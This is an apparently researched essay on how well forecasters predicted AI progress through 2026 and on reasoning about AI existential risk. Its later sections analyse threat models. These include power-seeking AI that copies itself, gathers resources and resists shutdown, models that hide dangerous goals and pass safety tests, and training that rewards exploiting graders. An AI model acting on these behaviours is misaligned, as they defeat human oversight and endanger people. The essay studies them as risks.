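| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

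Todd did better on the time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of the year, but may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies. The revenue figures deserve particular attention because they reflect what customers buy rather than test results or the wording of a forecasting question.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2023 AI researchers also estimated when AI would be able to do mathematical research. The averaged forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top journal was 22 years, or about 2045. For solving a long-standing open problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, it was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median for an achievement of this kind was about 2054.

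Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 23 months after that survey, so the survey's median was about 28 years too late. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The experts on the LEAP panel came somewhat closer, but they answered an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. Their median forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Todd gave 7% by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off". He writes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

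People contributed to the proofs, so it is slightly debatable whether the survey's milestone has been met. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the first strategies. A strict judge might require a system to do all of that alone. But with hundreds of problems solved, this objection can hardly explain more than a small part of a 28-year error.

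Mathematicians were as surprised as the AI researchers. After OpenAI announced a large batch of solutions on October 6, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected immediate reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens writes there that one of the results, known as Quasi-Riemann, had seemed like "complete science fiction". OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems used Roman Sauer's favorite trick, a construction from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave in the long run) that he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun.

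Almost everyone missed this. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The 2023 survey suggests another reason. Respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how much talent a person needs for them, since they expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than it could publish in a top mathematics journal. But a developer can run millions of attempts at a proof and have a program check every one, while a robot needs walls, cables and time for each attempt at wiring a house. Forecasters who ranked tasks by how easily a program could check the work would probably have put mathematics much earlier.

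### Two pictures of future AI

In June 2023 Steinhardt described a typical frontier model of 2030. It would probably be better than people at programming, hacking and mathematics. Its owner could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months, about as much as nine million people would do in that time. Because the copies would be identical, they could pool what each learned.

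Three and a half years later, the part about mathematics has come true. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that frontier systems "have recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". The number of copies also looks about right already, judging by Chan and colleagues' rough estimate of 20 million automated researchers for OpenAI.

The models fall furthest short of Steinhardt's description in learning from experience, as their failure to improve at a board game in July suggests. He was describing 2030, which is still more than three years away, so this could change.

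*AI 2027* gave many more numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compares it with the world of early 2026. Measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, newer data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has superintelligence arriving 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months and arrive around November 2028. The writers warn against calculating the dates this directly, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay progress. Research by AI systems would speed it up.

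The grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by first grouping the predictions by category. Treating each prediction individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this method worse. Publishing the lower figure counts in their favor, since they were grading their own work.

A score of 75% means that *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but nearly every other forecast discussed so far was too slow by a wider margin. Even *AI 2027* was too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's most dramatic claims are about AI systems that take over research and then deceive their makers. Revenue in 2026 is weak evidence for those claims, so these results don't justify concluding that the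 rest of the scenario will follow with a short delay.

### Forecasts that came too early

AI also has a long history of failed predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion that same year, thought someone would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. Neither had anything like a scaling law or a capability index to extrapolate from, so their errors are weak evidence about how reliable the methods of 2026 are, but they do show that brilliant people who know the subject well can be wrong by decades.

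Driverless cars are a more instructive case, because the technology worked in demonstrations for years before companies could sell it widely. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and took years to expand to other large cities. Companies struggled to make the cars reliable enough. A car that handles 99.99% of miles without a serious mistake makes one every 10,000 miles, whereas human drivers in the United States go nearly 100 million miles for each death on the road. Time horizons at 50% or even 80% success don't show whether AI can do work that requires this much reliability.

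In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Software did become good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scans, so his forecast about capability was closer to correct than his advice about training. But the ability to read images did not let software replace doctors, who are also legally responsible for the results.

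Many predictions by the heads of AI companies have not come true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent AI predictions and had settled five by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The four that failed were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code.

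The ledger's success rate of one in five is low partly because it treats a forecast that misses by eight months like one that misses by thirty years. It also selects the loudest predictions, which are probably among the most extreme. By late 2025 AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, so on that narrower measure Amodei's prediction came true, but later than he said. Todd's rule of thumb is that things company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18. The leaders' forecasts were still too optimistic, but they were more accurate than most forecasts from people without a commercial interest. The rule fits predictions about what models can do in software and mathematics, not predictions about robots or hospitals.

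Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and total employment by now, and they were right. In early 2025 Todd expected that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. Making every forecast more aggressive would have made these ones less accurate.

### Whether benchmarks are a fair test

Nearly all the forecasts that turned out too cautious were about programming, mathematics and exam questions. People write forecasting questions about existing benchmarks, and developers train their models to do well on them. Judging forecasters by such questions will therefore make them look more cautious than they were about AI in general.

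The gap can be large, judging by Naam's figures for real research work and the models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks. If someone had run a contest on that kind of work in 2022, the forecasters might have been roughly right.

Revenue and open mathematical problems answer part of this objection. Nobody designed the Riemann hypothesis to be easy to grade, although software can check a proof of it, just as it can check benchmark answers. AI use at work also exceeded forecasts. Most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a much smaller surprise than those in mathematics. The bias is therefore probably real, but it explains how large the errors were better than it explains why the forecasts were too low.

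The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were more than 30 times too high. They underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in industrial equipment, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Forecasts about mathematics and driverless cars show a similar contrast.

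Accurate benchmark forecasts do not show who is right about the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. TheAI progress forecasts of the group that expected it later were slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts was also unrelated to how high they put the risk of catastrophe.

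Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Erdil regards benchmarks as a poor guide to how close AI is to doing whole jobs. If he is right, someone could forecast every benchmark perfectly until they all reached 100% and still not know when AI would do a scientist's work.

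Past errors are also a poor basis for correcting forecasts mechanically, because many forecasters have already changed their dates in response to the news. Todd's forecasts, for example, became more accurate once Todd stopped expecting a return to the slower trend. If everyone has made the same correction, progress could as easily fall short of the new forecasts as exceed them.

### What forecasters expect now

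In November 2026, several well-known people announced much earlier forecasts for advanced AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI went from solving competition math problems to solving famous ones.

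The strength of that argument depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. Software can score many AI experiments automatically, which favors Patel. But an experiment also needs computing power and sometimes weeks of training, whereas a proof attempt needs far less of both and a program can check it right away. The evidence from mathematics seems to give anyone reason to doubt a confident "not this decade" without supporting a particular year.

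Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (2026). He thinks that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano told Patel a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. This forecast combines a claim about how fast capabilities will grow with one about how the systems will behave, and evidence about speed can support only the first.

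Erdil is the most prominent of those who expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years away.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
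| AI Futures Project | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat less than 50% in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Patel | By 2030 | AI that matches the best experts in every field |
| Erdil | Median 2040 | Full automation |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 2047 | High-level machine intelligence |

The forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different milestones. Patel and the AI Futures Project could both be right, and so could Patel and Erdil if robots take an extra decade. But Sarma and colleagues think different definitions explain only some of the spread, since people with the same training looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

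Mowshowitz criticizes the many people who moved their dates only after METR's report on Anthropic, when the company had already been describing its faster pace for months. In his view, forecasters who needed the report to believe it were correcting an old mistake rather than learning something new. He also worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

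Large groups of experts remain more cautious than these individuals, though their published answers are older. In the first full LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Most of the panel's forecasts were far below those of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

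AI Impacts describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" in the title of its page on the 2024 survey. Respondents completed that survey before nearly all the results described above, including the Olympiad medal. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A person can hold that policy view without expecting human-level AI soon.

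### The OECD's four scenarios

Some institutions have decided not to give dates at all. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a working paper in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four kinds of future:

- **Progress stalls.** Models stay at about the level of late 2025. They quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help.
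- **Progress slows.** By 2030 they can do clearly described tasks that take people hours or days, while people check the important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** They can do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, with only general direction. They still learn poorly from experience and struggle in messy situations.
- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own. Robots mostly still lag behind people.

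Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assigned no probabilities to the four futures. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted agreed, and had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. Withholding probabilities is honest, but it gives a government no basis for deciding how much to spend preparing for each future.

The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and events since then have narrowed the range. Frontier models now succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a person about a week. In software, AI has therefore passed the first scenario and reached roughly what the second describes for 2030. At the recent rate of progress, it would reach the same success rate on month-long software tasks in mid-2027, and 80% reliability in 2028, well before the date in the third scenario.

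The match is looser outside software. The third scenario includes dealing with other people and running for long periods with little supervision, and neither has a comparable trend line. Progress could still stall. But if it stalled today, the world would still have the models of late 2026, which can already prove famous theorems, and a government planning for the first scenario should start from those models.

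## Whether foreseeable AI progress should raise concern now

When a company releases a much better AI model, some people who try it become more worried about existential risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this pattern in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. The reaction makes sense if the model surprised them, but some of them, including Carlsmith, had already expected AI to improve quickly. He argues that people who expect much better models should worry about them now, so that they aren't much more alarmed when the models arrive.

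In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted an accusation that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Well-known researchers had been giving similar figures for years. It was reasonable for readers seeing such figures for the first time to become more worried, but those who already knew of them had less reason to change their minds.

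### The averaging rule

Carlsmith's argument uses Bayesian reasoning, in which a person gives each claim a probability, called a credence, and revises it as evidence comes in. A Bayesian's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then years away, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their credence today should be:

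0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person can predict that their concern will probably rise without breaking the rule, which only forbids expecting a rise on average. There is an 80% chance of a rise of 8 points and a 20% chance of a fall of 32 points, so the average expected change is zero.

People can break the rule without noticing. Suppose the same person finds GPT-6 hard to picture and guesses that they would put catastrophe at only 20% if it turned out scary smart. That gives 18% today. Then GPT-6 arrives, and they find themselves at 50%. Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet. Before the release, this person agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, so they expect it to be worth $20 to them. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30. (Nobody could easily collect on such a bet, but it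 shows that the two beliefs conflict.)

The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Take someone whose credence is 1%, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches 10%. In the futures where it does, catastrophe is at least 10% likely by that person's own judgment at the time. Those futures alone contribute at least q × 10% to today's credence, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So:

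q × 10% ≤ 1%, which means q ≤ 10%

The same steps work for any credence c and any multiple k. If q is the chance that the credence ever rises k-fold, then q × kc ≤ c, so q is at most 1/k. For example, a person should think it at most 50% likely that their credence will ever double.

These are upper limits, and the real chance is usually lower. The person at 1% can have a 10% chance of reaching a credence of 10% only if their credence falls to zero in every other future. If their credence would fall only to 0.5% in those futures, the chance is about 5%.

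The limits are strictest for people who think the risk is very low. The philosopher David Thorstad once put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone who believes that should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If an impressive new model raises their estimate to 1%, they should have considered a model that impressive almost impossible beforehand. The same limits apply to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

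Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people who are waiting for the argument to become academically respectable. Suppose someone puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument, but thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that publication would raise their estimate above 1%. That possibility alone contributes more than one in a thousand, so their current estimate is too low.

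### When concern should be expected to rise

A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, as evidence confirms their view. Carlsmith asks such people what reassuring news they expect, such as a slowdown in AI progress or a better understanding of how models work internally. If they expect to become more worried, their current estimate of the risk is probably too low.

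He allows an exception, based on an example from Katja Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers. A boat is heading down a river that probably has a waterfall, though most likely a small, survivable one. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. Passengers who reach that point and see no sign should become more worried, even though they will probably be fine.

Someone can think they will probably become more worried about AI without being mistaken now. Suppose they give powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does and no chance otherwise. Their estimate of the risk now should be 0.6 × 10%, or 6%. There is a 60% chance that this estimate will rise to 10% when powerful AI arrives, balanced by a 40% chance that it will fall to zero because the date passes without it.

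The more confident they are that powerful AI is coming, the smaller this rise can be:

| Chance of powerful AI | Concern now | Concern once it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 10% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 10% |

Suppose someone is 95% sure that powerful AI will arrive and puts the risk of existential catastrophe from it at 10% if it does. Their estimate today should be 9.5%, so the AI's arrival should add only half a point. If their estimate jumps to 50%, the arrival alone can't explain the change. They may have learned something else, such as how the system behaves, but by their own numbers the chance of their estimate ever reaching 50% was at most 19%. If they learned nothing else, 10% didn't accurately describe what they would believe once powerful AI arrived.

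Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. On reflection, he expected that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than that figure suggested. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He is not sure he had received enough new evidence to justify doubling it, and he may have been wrong before. He advises people who find themselves in this position to admit the error rather than defend the old number.

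The averaging rule can also show how much concern a forecast of progress justifies. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Assuming AGI raised the estimate of the median superforecaster who answered from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the median expert from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster with these median estimates who has since become nearly certain of AGI by 2070 should therefore already put the risk close to 1%, more than four times the old figure. More confidence in AI progress can't raise that estimate above 1% unless they also change their mind about what AGI would do.

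### Why capability might bring existential risk

The 10% in the waterfall calculation has to come from an argument about what very capable systems would do, not from a benchmark or time horizon. Carlsmith's 2021 report is one of the most careful attempts at such an argument.

The argument for concern starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans could usually carry them out better if it had more money and computing power, and if nobody could shut it down. Developers train a model until its measured behavior scores well, rather than choosing its goals directly, so they may not know what goals it has picked up. A capable system that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it, which other dangerous technology doesn't do. Radiation from a damaged reactor, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

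People often argue that humanity's fate could come to depend on more intelligent AI, just as the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI they build.

Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true. The steps concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same steps, in a project funded by Carlsmith's employer.

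| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
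| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. For the last three steps, they get 0.5% and he gets 25%. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be possible and tempting to use, but put the chance of these ending in catastrophe about fifty times lower. Their low overall estimate therefore doesn't come from doubts about AI progress.

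When asked directly about all six steps together, the superforecasters said 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Carlsmith warned that long arguments have this problem. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, for example if someone built such a system out of curiosity rather than for profit. His 5% is a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI alone.

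### Where the two sides part

The largest disagreement in the table is about the fifth step. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far short of humanity losing control of its future. To cause that loss of control, AI systems would have to defeat humanity after people had already seen how dangerous the systems were.

Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might gain power. They could break into computers, run many copies of themselves, earn or steal money, and persuade or pay people to help. The more factories and weapons are automated, the less they would need people. But power-seeking is harder when people are looking for it, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and defenders would have AI too. Societies also sometimes react strongly to accidents, as when several countries cut back nuclear power. The reaction might not be enough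 if AI were improving very quickly, or if safer systems performed worse and cautious companies lost business to reckless ones.

The fourth step depends on similar considerations. Smaller accidents would probably come first, and companies have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But many companies and governments will have access to such systems, and the risk may depend mostly on the least careful of them.

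The sixth step is partly a moral question, since someone might think a future run by AI systems could be good. The superforecasters' good forecasting record gives them little authority on the moral part. Replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The gap was similar in the 2022 tournament, where the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go after them. This is a good argument about extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's scenario, in which humanity could lose power permanently while most people stay alive.

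The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, suggested in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* that many of the tournament's participants had hardly met the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this in spring 2023 by bringing together 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, the skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

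The skeptics and the concerned group both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. If nearly all the risk comes from powerful AI, the skeptics' forecasts imply that it had roughly a 0.13% chance of causing existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's imply about 23%. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

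The superforecasters' short-term record doesn't settle the matter, and other forecasters with strong records have given much higher estimates. One such group, Samotsvety, gave misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over by 2100. Samotsvety may not be typical either, since most of its members had read at least part of Carlsmith's report and the group leans somewhat toward effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

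Newer forecasts link risk more directly to the speed of progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the LEAP panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. An expert who held these estimates and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6% now, and would raise it to 10% if rapid progress became certain.

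### Whether to trust gut reactions

When Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI in 2013, he laughed. Later he found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but for years the danger still seemed unreal to him. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing in theory that it will be horrible, but learn what that means only in the trenches. Distant events are hard to picture, so feeling calm about them is weak evidence that they are safe.

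The averaging rule can show that two beliefs conflict without showing which one is wrong. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% today but expects to put it at 40% after trying next year's model. They could raise today's estimate, or they could decide now that the jump would be an overreaction. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a fear of flying, who know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane but have no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. He trusts his future reactions to AI more than a fearful flyer's reactions, because he will have more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgment call.

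One way to check a reaction to an event is to ask whether the event was unexpected. In 2023 Carlsmith read about an experiment that put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a computer simulation. But he would have been almost certain beforehand that someone would build something like this, so the feeling gave him very little new information.

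People can also be too calm about AI progress. They get used to machines that play chess or write software better than they do, partly because the rest of life goes on as before. An AI system can then pass a milestone that once sounded frightening without frightening anyone. That calm may be justified, since some milestones turn out to mean less than people expected, but it may also come from having grown used to the progress.

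A gut reaction therefore seems most useful for checking one's own risk estimate. If people can already tell that a model they expect to see would alarm them, they should find out why before settling on a low estimate. The alarm is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is.

### What a new model can teach

A capability forecast leaves out most of what people would want to know about a future system. AI agents may be able to do a month of work by the middle of 2027, but the trend in time horizons doesn't show whether they will cheat, hide their mistakes or resist being shut down. People can learn things from a real model's behavior that they could not have worked out from its time horizon, and what they learn can reasonably make them more worried or less worried.

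Theoretical arguments rarely moved the skeptics in the 2023 project, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

A skeptic can wait for a demonstration before becoming more concerned and still follow the averaging rule, as long as their current estimate already includes the chance of one. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a skeptic puts existential risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming event. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, which averages to 1% when weighted by probability. About two-thirds of that 1% comes from the possibility of the event, even though it probably won't happen. If the skeptic ignored that possibility until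 the event happened, their estimate today would be 0.41%, less than half of what their own beliefs imply.

People can also learn by thinking longer about evidence they already have, which the averaging rule doesn't allow for. Carlsmith imagines someone who is asked how likely the next president is to be a potato. They say one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. Their credence has risen ten-billion-fold without new evidence, but it would be silly to accuse them of bad reasoning, because they never had a carefully worked-out number. Grace suggests that people can hold only some of the considerations in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which ones they happen to be thinking about. Someone may think properly about AI for the first time when a new model comes out, and their new view may be better than the old one even if the model didn't surprise them.

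Some dangers also give little warning. A driver's chance of an accident stays low until a second or two before the crash. If AI catastrophe is like that, people could watch each new model closely and learn almost nothing about the one that will cause it. Carlsmith expects at least some early signs, but he doesn't think anyone can rely on them.

### Whether good behavior should lower concern

If bad behavior by a new model should make people more worried, good behavior has to make them less worried, because their current worry should equal the probability-weighted average of how worried they might be after seeing how the model behaves. Carlsmith once heard a worried person say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and he replies that evidence doesn't work that way.

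Good behavior is less reassuring the more often a dangerous model would behave just as well. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time.

| Dangerous models that pass | Concern after a pass | Concern after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, the test catches most dangerous models, so passing it is strong evidence that a model is safe. In the last row, dangerous models pass as often as safe ones, so the result isn't evidence either way.

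Carlsmith gives a reason to fear the lower rows. A model with dangerous long-term goals might behave well long after its release, because openly seeking power too early would get it caught and corrected. If it could also recognize tests, it might pass nearly all of them. But such a model would need long-term goals, a reason to hide them and the skill to keep hiding them while people looked for signs of deception. Carlsmith was unsure how common that combination would be.

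The conclusion also depends on which models are behaving well. Good behavior from a system too weak to gain anything by seeking power is little evidence of how a stronger one that could succeed would behave. Good behavior is more reassuring when a model had a real opportunity to misbehave and no reason to think anyone was watching.

### Whether a precise number means anything

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses such odds in economic models but describes them as rough guesses.

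Experts' published estimates of the risk vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. It also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to study it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up.

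The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than the respondent's expertise does. When forecasting researchers asked the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples.

Carlsmith's estimate is not much more stable. When he tried low and high values for his six steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Given these ranges, the difference between his 5% and someone else's 7% is too small to matter.

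Someone who can say only that the risk is between 1% and 10% can still apply the averaging rule to both ends of the range. The chance that their estimate will ever reach 50% is then at most 2% at the low end and 20% at the high end. If they think their estimate will probably be at 50% after a few more years of AI progress, the whole range is too low.

Thorstad goes further and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound at all. Carlsmith replies that people's actions amount to bets about the future whether or not they name a number. That is true, but it doesn't make any particular number well founded. Thorstad's objection works better against someone who presents 5% as a measurement than against the general point about foreseeable progress. People who refuse to give a number can still ask whether the models they expect in 2028 would frighten them, and if so, why the prospect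 doesn't worry them now.

Some decisions may not depend on a precise probability. One participant on the skeptics' side of the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

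## Whether to act before more capable systems exist

Someone can worry about future AI systems and still want to wait before acting. Researchers will be able to study those systems directly once they exist, and rules written today may fit them badly. Waiting is sensible if a clear warning will come and leave enough time to respond, but people who want to act early doubt that this will happen.

### How long protection takes

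The lead time of a protective measure is the time between deciding on it and having it work. Anthropic's (2026) account of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, gives an example. The first version, from September 2023, described the protections the company would need once a model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic switched them on in May 2025, 20 months later. They include classifiers, programs that screen out dangerous requests and answers. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

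Laws can take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. The lead time for some measures is unknown. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable foreign hackers as "currently not possible".

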